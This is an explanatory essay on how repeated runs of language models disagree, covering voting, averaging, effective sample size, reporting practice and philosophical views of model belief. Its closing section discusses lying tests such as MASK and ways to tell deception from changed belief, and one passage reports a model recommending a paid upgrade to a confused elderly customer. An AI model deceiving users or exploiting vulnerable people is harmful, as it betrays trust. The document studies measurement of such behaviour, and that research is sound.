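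If each run also outputs a probability, the researcher can average the probabilities. If ten runs all give "yes" a probability of 70 per cent, the average is 70 per cent. If seven runs give it 95 per cent and three give it 5 per cent, the average is 68 per cent. The two averages are almost equal, although the probabilities are identical in the first set of runs and far apart in the second.

### What a vote does to the minority answer

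If a share p of runs give answer A and the rest give B, a vote over an odd number n of runs returns A with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Two separate votes disagree with probability 2Pₙ(1 − Pₙ). With p at 0.7 and five runs per vote, Pₙ is 0.837 and the votes disagree 27 per cent of the time. The table shows how often two results disagree for other splits:

| Split between A and B | Two single runs | Two votes of 5 | Two votes of 25 |
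|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55–45 | 50% | 48% | 42% |
| 70–30 | 42% | 27% | 3% |
| 90–10 | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |

When runs split evenly between two answers, a majority vote over any number of them is as random as a single run, and even 25 runs make little difference when the split is 55–45.

Voting doesn't change the answer distribution. If 1,000 people each ask the 70–30 question once, about 300 get the minority answer, however stable the vote is. The vote is also the same whether those 300 answers come from slips, a second method or an unsettled belief.

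Engineers at the job site Indeed show that voting over several runs can give a misleading estimate of single-run accuracy. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time on every two-option question, a majority vote of three runs is right 78 per cent of the time. In a simulation of a four-option classifier, the engineers calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals from votes of five runs, and none of the 2,000 intervals contained the true accuracy of a single run. They recommend evaluating votes only if the deployed system uses voting.

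### When the most common answer is wrong

Self-consistency, or voting over several traces, dates from 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. The guide's claim that accuracy improves steadily with more samples can't hold for every question. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 70 per cent of runs and the right answer in the rest, larger votes agree on the error more often, and the chance of a right answer falls from 30 per cent for a single run to 16 per cent for a vote of five and 2 per cent for a vote of 25.

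When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote across runs with less than half of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. A single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the vote levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64 answers. Only 20 per cent of the problems had a majority of right answers. On the other problems that the vote got right, the right answer won because the wrong answers were scattered, as random slips would be. The right answer appeared at least once on 88 per cent of the problems, but on many of these it lost the vote to a wrong answer.

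A higher average score can hide losses on individual questions. In Bahuguna's science test of Qwen2.5-7B, voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions. The largest loss was 47 percentage points, and a few questions gained as much as 66.

Althoubi found that voting over eight runs of MATH-500 closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike, even though reasoning makes wrong answers match more often, which should make voting less useful. Reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which a repeated error can win. In the two Qwen3 models, fewer than half of the runs were right on an average of 37 per cent of problems with reasoning off and 14 per cent with it on. Giving more weight to confident runs did not help, as none of 280 combinations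 of weighting method, model and test beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (November 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The majority vote over 16 runs was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 runs in only 43 per cent of cases. They then drew eight more runs and replaced the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. They rarely replaced it when the threshold was five or six runs, and never when it was seven or eight.

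This is mostly to be expected, because new runs from the same prompt come from the same distribution. With a 70–30 split, five or more of eight new runs choose the minority answer only 6 per cent of the time. When the original vote was wrong, the new runs usually did not agree on an answer, so many of the wrong votes were not errors the model repeated reliably.

Having the model write programs changes the distribution of its answers. When at least six of eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the vote, replacing the vote with that answer corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Some wrong votes therefore seem to come from the way the model reasons in text, although the experiment doesn't isolate what made the programs better.

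### Averaging probabilities in *The Hot Mess of AI*

Hägele and colleagues averaged stated probabilities instead of counting votes. They collected 320 responses from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each with a probability for every option, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) also fell.

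Averaging E independent quantities with the same variance divides that variance by E, whatever causes them to vary. This reduction therefore can't show whether the runs differed because of slips, competing methods or an unsettled belief.

The same arithmetic applies when each run chooses a single option, as in the earlier example, where six runs correctly answered A and four answered B. Averaging over groups of 32 runs leaves the bias at 0.32 but reduces the variance from 0.48 to 0.015, so bias makes up about 96 per cent of the remaining error. Two single runs still disagree 48 per cent of the time.

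Averaging probabilities leaves the bias unchanged, but taking a majority vote changes it. A large enough vote nearly always returns A, so the bias falls almost to 0 if A is right. If B is right, the bias rises from 0.72 to almost 2, the maximum. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for an AI system that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

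Averaging can also reveal a pattern that is weak in single runs. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the reaction times of 120 people on a task of choosing the better of two explanations for a short story. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was 0.41 with one run under greedy decoding and 0.55 with the average of 25 sampled runs. The estimate became stable after 19 runs for GPT-OSS-20B and after 8 for DeepSeek-R1. The single run and the sampled runs also used different temperatures, so averaging may not explain the whole increase.

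### Unanimous and narrow votes

*Route-Verify-Vote*, from October 2026, shows how much disagreement between runs a vote can hide. Its 1,000 reasoning questions had four options, any number of which could be correct. Any two of the 16 runs differed on 179 to 248 questions, with an average of 214, or about 21 per cent. On the 543 questions without a unanimous answer, two runs differed about 39 per cent of the time. The other 457 questions may also have a minority answer that did not appear in these runs. If a minority answer has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each run, it will be absent from all 16 runs 19 per cent of the time.

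After 16 more runs, the winning answer changed on 33 of the questions with narrow votes. These included 29 of the 90 questions with an original lead of at most two votes, or nearly a third of the 90, but only four of the 111 questions with a lead of three to six. The new totals included the original runs, so two entirely separate votes would have differed more often.

Voting over more runs made the overall score steadier. Single runs averaged 70.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points. Votes over 512 runs averaged 77.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points over five repeats. Those votes alone would make the system look extremely consistent, though its single runs disagreed on a fifth of the questions.

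Most of the extra runs were unnecessary. The system reached the same 77.3 per cent with an average of 63 runs per question when it stopped once one answer led by 12 votes, or after 512 runs. A lead of 12 becomes weaker evidence as runs accumulate, since it means 22 votes to 10 after 32 runs but 262 to 250 after 512.

### Subtracting sampling noise

Too few runs can make a consistent model appear to contradict itself. Suppose a model answers yes in six of ten runs with one wording of a question and in four of ten with another. The majority answer has changed, but a model that answers yes half the time with either wording could easily produce these counts.

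Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, correct for this by subtracting the variance that sampling alone would cause. If p̂ₖ is the share of yes answers for wording k, p̄ is the average over K wordings, and each wording has n runs, the remaining variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2-\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\right).$$

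In the example, the observed variance is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and the expected sampling variance is 0.25/10, or 0.025. The difference is negative, so the estimated variance between wordings is set to zero, and the counts give no evidence of a contradiction. This does not prove that the wordings are equivalent, because ten runs are too few to rule out a real difference of 20 points. With 60 and 40 yes answers out of 100, the observed variance is still 0.02, but the sampling variance falls to 0.0025. The remaining variance is 0.0175, a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between wordings.

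Libert and colleagues gave nine models three simulated dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. Each dilemma had five levels of severity and five wordings per level, with 100 runs for each combination. The share of runs in which a model took the action differed between wordings by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models it differed by more than 50 points in at least one case. These differences are too large to be explained by sampling error, since the standard error of each share is at most 5 points with 100 runs.

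A smaller check on models that score robots' progress from images gave a similar result. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found an average standard deviation of 0.09 when researchers repeated the same instruction and 0.52 when they reworded it.

Whether an effect counts as significant also depends on what researchers compare it with. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined the effects of changing a specific detail in a prompt. Of 14 effects that were statistically significant compared with repeated runs, 12 were not significant compared with paraphrases. Comparing with repeated runs tests whether the change had any effect beyond resampling, while comparing with paraphrases tests whether it mattered more than ordinary rewording. The two tests also used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all 12 differences.

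### Splits that a mean conceals

Averaging can also hide a split between runs. If a model rates an essay 1 out of 5 in half of its runs and 5 in the other half, the mean is 3, a rating the model never gave. Adding more runs makes the estimate of the mean more precise, but the mean still doesn't show the split.

For this reason, Libert and colleagues measure decisiveness separately from stability across wordings. A model that answers yes half the time under every wording is perfectly stable but not decisive. For one level of severity, decisiveness is 1 − 4p̄(1 − p̄), which for two options is 1 minus twice the disagreement rate. It is 1 for a model that always gives the same verdict, 0.16 for a 70–30 split and 0 for an even split.

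In a dilemma about disclosing a company's data policy, six of the nine models scored below 0.20. Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt led to opposite verdicts about half the time. The score doesn't establish this, because p̄ is an average over five wordings. A model that always disclosed the policy under three wordings and never under the other two would score 0.04, even though its runs on any one wording always agreed.

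Averaging runs separately at each level of severity keeps differences between the levels visible. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a paid upgrade to a confused elderly customer in 96 per cent of runs at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. The model was consistent at both prices and changed its recommendation as the price rose. Averaging the two figures would give 49 per cent, which would look like indecision.

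### The effective number of runs

All of these calculations assume independent runs. If the outcomes of n runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, each pair adds to the variance of their average. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds up these contributions to show that the average is only as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

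Fresh runs from one prompt are close to independent. Bay and Yearick estimated a correlation of 0.0007 from five separate sessions with the same model. At that correlation, 256 runs are equivalent to about 217 independent ones. Runs generated from a shared prefix count for much less, because they all share any choices already made in it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations of one prefix are equivalent to only five independent runs.

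The correlation can be much higher if the prefix already contains the choice of method. In the earlier yes-or-no example with two methods, two continuations of the same randomly chosen prefix have a correlation of 0.57, equal to the share of variance that the method explains. A hundred continuations of one prefix estimate the full answer distribution less precisely than two fresh runs, while ten continuations from each of ten prefixes are about as precise as 16 fresh runs. Continuations of a single prefix are still useful for estimating what happens after that prefix.

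Pooling questions can create a correlation between runs that doesn't come from shared reasoning, because runs tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 when they pooled questions, but only 0.0007 within questions in the same data. The pooled figure shows that adding questions improves a benchmark average more than adding runs does, but it doesn't mean that a vote on one question has only two or three effective voters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that judge whether responses are correct. Two reasoning models appeared to have unusually correlated judgments until the researchers analysed correct and incorrect responses separately.

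Bay and Yearick's comparison of repeated runs with panels of different models doesn't show that the panels are less independent. They contrast the near-independence of reruns with the finding in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones. The judges' average correlation of 0.39 was measured across many items, so it includes the effect of difficulty, as does the almost identical pooled correlation of 0.40 for reruns of a single model.

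### What a consistency report should state

Researchers reporting consistency should first state whether their results describe single runs, votes or averaged probabilities, and how many runs each vote or average combines. They should also give the model version, the exact prompt and the settings, and state whether the runs started fresh or shared a prefix. If they compare prompt wordings, they should report how much the results vary between runs of each wording.

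The number of runs needed depends on the claim. For an average over many questions, engineers at Indeed recommend starting with three to five runs per question. They calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test, with replacement, and keeping all of a question's runs together. Claims about individual questions need many more runs. Hägele and colleagues found that their averages settled at around 30 samples per question, but they warn that estimates for single questions may not settle by then.

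The most useful thing to publish is the count of every answer to every question, including unfinished runs. Readers can use the counts to calculate the disagreement rate or the result of a vote, but they can't recover the counts from an average. For example, 100 fresh runs on one question might give 68 yes answers and 29 no answers, with 3 runs unfinished. The share of yes among completed runs is then 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 78. Two completed runs disagree 42 per cent of the time, and a vote over 25 of them would return yes about 98 per cent of the time if the true share is 70 per cent.

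## What a model believes when its answer depends on the run

If 70 per cent of a model's runs answer A and the rest answer B, it is unclear what the model believes. It may believe A, or it may be 70 per cent confident in A. Each run may form its own belief, or the model may have no belief on the question. These possibilities lead to different predictions about the model's bets, stated confidence and answers to follow-up questions, so experiments can help decide between them. The conclusion also depends on what counts as a belief and on which entity has it, such as the model or a single run.

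### Four candidate answers

Perhaps the model believes its most common answer, A, and the runs that end in B contain mistakes. In that case, a model that has answered B should usually return to A when it rechecks, and it should act on A when asked the same question in another form. The main difficulty is that this view treats a 51–49 split like a 99–1 split. Many B runs also don't look like mistakes to the model, since it can state high confidence in B and then stand by it.

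The answer distribution could instead be a degree of belief, so that a model that answers A in 70 per cent of runs is 70 per cent sure of A. It should then say so when asked. It should also accept a bet on A that wins one point or loses two, and refuse one that wins one point or loses three. But the split can have causes unrelated to how sure the model is. A model that is certain of its method but drops a minus sign in 30 per cent of runs produces the same split. Lowering the temperature can also change the split, because it makes the most probable tokens more likely, but it would be odd to say that the model had become more certain.

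A third possibility is that the belief belongs to the instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context, including the reasoning it has already written. Instances that reason their way to different answers would then hold different beliefs, as two people with the same information can. If so, answers to related questions should be more consistent within a run than between runs. But a model that has written "so the answer is B" tends to continue with text that fits B, so that consistency could come from imitating consistent writing instead of from belief.

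If the model has no belief about the question, its answers to related questions should not fit together at all. It might call an event likely, refuse a favourable bet on it, and reverse both answers after a small change of wording. Having no belief is hard to distinguish from having a belief near 50 per cent, because both produce mixed answers to a single yes-or-no question. But someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even will still accept good bets on it and refuse bad ones, so only a range of questions can distinguish the two cases.

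### Standards for ascribing a belief

Interpretationism defines a system's beliefs by how well they predict its behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett called a system intentional if people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply the idea to language models. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that no particular internal state has to correspond to the belief. By this standard, the best of the four candidates is the one that most accurately predicts the model's other behaviour.

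The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view is similar but puts less weight on rationality. For him, believing there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to go there for a beer, to say yes if asked, and to be surprised if the fridge is empty. The mechanism behind these dispositions doesn't matter. A model whose runs split 70–30 has only part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief in A, and he gives no exact point at which a partial pattern counts as belief.

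Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model because they think its behaviour is thin evidence. Economists can find out what a person believes by paying for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the model's computation. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal marker of truth or confidence that meets four criteria, each of which is a matter of degree:

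- **Accuracy:** the marker is mostly right on settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it follows logic and probability, and it stays the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output, so that altering the marker changes what the model writes.

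Meeting one criterion is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested a published method that classified statements as true or false from a model's hidden states, with more than 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The method had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

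These criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should relate over time, and suggest only that some stability within a single conversation may be reasonable. Because a model keeps no memory from one run to the next, two runs that answer A and B don't violate coherence as Herrmann and Levinstein define it. A marker that met all four criteria could still help explain why the answers differ. If it indicated A even at the end of runs that answered B, the B answers would look like slips. If it indicated whichever answer each run had reached, the instances would seem to hold different beliefs.

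Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, combine the two approaches by examining both internal representations and dispositions to act.

### Which entity holds the belief

If one run answers A and another answers B, this is a self-contradiction only if both runs belong to the same believer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" tied to a conversation thread, not to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. Each repeated run starts a new thread, so on this view the two answers come from two quasi-agents that disagree.

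In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what holds the beliefs. The model itself is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function and behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one processor can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. They find the virtual instance more promising, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computation takes place.

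The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a single believer lasts through a conversation. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation with the next. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view and defend the idea that the characters in conversations can have minds. Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by pointing to the attention mechanism, which passes stored vectors from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such connections (8 key-value heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). Some of these connections carry plans. For example, when Claude wrote a couplet, a representation of the rhyme word "rabbit" was active before it began the second line.

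The number of connections doesn't fully answer Birch, since the same model can rebuild nearly identical vectors by reprocessing the transcript. Servers routinely do this, as Beckmann and Butlin themselves explain. The weights and the text therefore determine almost everything in the vectors. This is convenient for researchers doing repeated runs, because giving a model the same text again also restores its internal state, apart from small rounding differences.

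*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that most reasoning happens in the hidden states and that the written trace shows only part of it. If so, an instance could form a belief before writing it down, and many continuations generated from a shared prefix would still all start from that belief.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider two views based on personas, such as the helpful assistant, which are stable profiles of values and traits. On the first view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. On the second, it is the machinery behind a persona, so every conversation with the same assistant belongs to one mind. That mind could believe a claim in one conversation and deny it in another. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because the change is explained by different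 experiences.

That defence is harder to maintain for repeated runs. In their example, two users tell the model conflicting things, whereas here every branch receives the same prompt and they diverge only because tokens are chosen at random. A defender could count each branch's own reasoning as its experience, but that would explain the belief mostly in terms of the instance.

### One number behind sixteen answers

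In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist standard. If a model has a degree of belief about a yes-or-no question, one number should predict its answers to many different prompts about that question.

Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, were tested on 500 cases in each of three domains. They judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average outcome. Each model answered 16 prompts about each case at a temperature of 1. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so the 16 answers came from 16 separate runs.

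In three prompts, the model had to state how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 expressed each of four probability thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of one third, the model was told to act if the probability was at least 33.3 per cent, offered a bet that won two points or lost one, or told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone maximising the average result would make the same decision in all three versions.

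Smolin and Wilder represent the degree of belief by a number z between 0 and 1. For a decision j, the probability of choosing to act is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),\qquad \text{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The model is equally likely to act or not when its belief z equals a threshold set by α and β. The slope β, which must be positive, controls how sharply behaviour changes around that threshold. If the threshold is one third and the slope is 4, the model acts 94 per cent of the time at z = 0.5 and 6 per cent of the time at z = 0.2. With a slope of 0.5, it acts 59 per cent and 41 per cent of the time, so its belief has little influence on what it does.

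To test the idea, they fitted the formula on some cases and made predictions for others. They inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference.

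For the strongest models, the predictions were also accurate in situations left out of the fitting, whether the researchers had withheld one way of presenting the decision, one domain, or both. A single reported probability captured more than 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. This gap was mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, which eases Herrmann and Levinstein's worry that we can learn nothing from the bets of a model that cannot be paid.

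These results count against the view that capable models have no beliefs on such questions. If fresh runs had little in common, answers from some runs could not predict answers from others. The evidence is weaker for any individual case, because concordance compares cases, and almost any sensible method will rank a 70-year-old with high blood pressure above a healthy 25-year-old. Predictions can be good across 500 patients even if runs disagree about one difficult patient.

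The formula also shows why a 70–30 split need not mean 70 per cent confidence. The share of yes answers matches the model's belief at every level only if the slope is 1 and the threshold is one half. With the same threshold and a slope of 4, a model says yes in 97 per cent of runs when its belief is 70 per cent, and in 70 per cent of runs when its belief is 55 per cent. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to acting on a sharp threshold, so the share of runs that give an answer probably exaggerates how sure these models are.

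With a sharp threshold, a 70–30 split has two possible explanations. The model's belief could be just above the threshold in every run, with chance deciding the answer. Or 70 per cent of traces could raise the belief to 0.8 while the rest lower it to 0.2. Sampling the answer repeatedly from a single trace would distinguish the two, because the answers would still be split in the first case and would nearly all agree in the second.

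### How much the reasoning changes the belief

Smolin and Wilder ran a test of this kind with reported probabilities. For each of 30 cases per domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, under a prompt that did not ask for a number. Using each piece as a prefix, the researchers then drew five answers to the prompt that asks for a probability, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain.

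They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here, each prefix forms a group. Suppose half the possible prefixes for one patient lead to reports that average 20 per cent, and the other half to reports that average 40 per cent. The averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If reports from each prefix also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the intraclass correlation is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. Two reports typically differ by about 14 points if they share a prefix and by 20 if they come from different prefixes. At a correlation of 0, sharing a prefix would make no difference, and at 1, all reports from a prefix would be identical.

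The measured correlations were typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation in a case's reported probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had already written. With five prefixes and five answers each, differences between prefixes would account for 17 per cent of the variation on average even if the prefix had no effect. If 0.5 were the raw share, correcting for chance would still leave a correlation of 0.44.

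In a second test, the researchers checked whether a shared prefix also helps to predict decisions. They generated 20 prefixes per case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each one. To predict the answers to some prompts, they inferred z from the answers to the others, taken from either the same prefix or a different one. Predictions based on a different prefix were usually still better than chance, but those based on the same prefix were generally more accurate, sometimes by a lot.

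The findings support a mixture of two candidates. Instances of one model share an estimate that comes from training and the prompt, and each instance revises it as it reasons. The modal-answer view fits less well because it implies that differences between prefixes are mistakes, even though those differences affect the model's later decisions consistently.

The branching tests used only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The prefixes were ordinary responses to a request for reasoning, and Gemma 3 12B is not a reasoning model, so the share of variation that lies between prefixes could be quite different for traces of 20,000 tokens. The intraclass correlation is also a relative measure, so it can be 0.5 whether reports range from 10 to 90 per cent or only from 29 to 31. The half of the variation that remains within prefixes may not be noise, because the probability prompt asked the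 model to reason again before giving its number.

The clustering might also come from the text more than from the model. If a prefix calls the disease "quite unlikely", any competent reader would give a low number. Researchers could test this by having a different model read the same prefixes, as Zhai and colleagues did with partial solutions. If the second model gave the same probabilities, the shared text would explain the agreement without any belief specific to the instance that wrote it.

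### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model may be more accurate when it reports how likely something is than when it reports why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) start from Schwitzgebel's view and look for stable priorities behind simple choices. In one theme, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then named the attribute that mattered most. Each drug was better in some way, so neither was obviously the correct choice.

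The researchers tested four model families, each with thinking on and off, on choices between drugs, public policies and software. They fitted a formula that weights each attribute to each model's choices on 400 problems, then tested it on 100 new ones. Each problem had four versions, with the attributes and options in different orders, and the researchers took three samples of each version. The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices. The decisive attribute according to the formula matched the one the model named only 61.0 per cent of the time.

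Some mismatches occurred when two attributes mattered almost equally. When one attribute clearly dominated, only 11 per cent of the model's stated reasons differed from the formula's. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, while removing the one the model named changed it 36 per cent of the time. The formula was therefore often a better guide to what drove the choice than the model's explanation.

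Any two of the 12 choices collected for a problem, across prompt versions and repeated samples, matched 73 per cent of the time on average. Because the versions ordered the prompt differently, this figure does not measure agreement between identical runs. In every theme, turning thinking on made the stated reasons match the formula more often for three of the four model families. The exception was Ministral, whose thinking version was trained separately, so its results may also reflect other differences. Thinking also made choices less predictable in 8 of 12 comparisons, possibly because reasoning led the models to weigh attributes in ways that fixed weights cannot capture.

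Freedman and Toni attribute only a weak form of belief to the model, limited to this kind of decision. They don't show that the priorities connect with anything else the model represents about drugs or policies. The results suggest that a model can have a stable tendency even when its choices vary between runs, and that asking it why it answered B is an unreliable way to find out what made that run different.

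### The sceptics' case

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. For example, a simple medical risk calculator might compute a probability from a patient's age and blood pressure and recommend screening above a chosen threshold. It would pass their test almost perfectly, because that probability predicts everything it does, yet few people would say it believes anything about the patient.

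DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. An interpretationist can reply that we can easily predict a calculator's behaviour without mentioning belief, but not the behaviour of a language model that bets, explains and votes. That reply depends on how much simpler it is to explain the model's behaviour in terms of belief, and 16 prompts about one probability are a narrow test of that.

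Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If so, a run that outputs "yes" and one that outputs "no" do not disagree, because neither output asserts anything. The disagreement rate would still be a useful measure of reliability, but it would not be evidence of a divided or unsettled mind.

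Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common argument that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They reason that a system's goal does not determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things along the way. A model could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This shows only that belief is possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the conclusion that no representation in current models meets their criteria for belief.

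### Tests of lying and deception

Tests of honesty have to establish what a model believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. Smolin and Wilder point to MASK, a benchmark for lying, which assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and compare its statements with them.

Run-to-run variation can make an honest model appear to lie. Suppose a researcher asks a neutral question once to establish the model's belief, then asks it again under pressure to lie. If the model gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time in both situations, the two responses will differ 42 per cent of the time, even though the pressure had no effect. Using the majority answer from 25 neutral runs as the belief lowers this only to about 31 per cent, because the single answer under pressure still varies.

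The opposite error is also possible. If the pressure makes the same model answer B every time, a test that compares one run of each kind will still miss the change 30 per cent of the time, because the neutral run will also give B. Comparing many runs of each kind avoids both errors. A rise in B from 30 to 100 per cent shows that the pressure changed the model's answers.

Even then, the model may not have lied. The pressure could have changed its reasoning so that each instance came to believe B, which would be closer to wishful thinking than to deception. The branching results suggest a way to check. A researcher could cut each trace just before the model states its answer, then use several prompts to elicit a probability, a bet and a decision from the same prefix. An instance that then asserts B while its other answers favour A is a much better candidate for lying than one whose answers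 all favour B.

A model that lies about its answer may also misreport its confidence, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure belief internally. But Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which an internal direction that separates true claims from false ones changed with the persona the model had adopted. If pressure shifts the persona, the internal reading may shift too and match the false statement. Ordinary role-play seems different, because in another study they cite, models that convincingly played historical figures kept their representations of truth largely intact. An internal reading might therefore still distinguish a model that is playing a part from one whose belief has changed.
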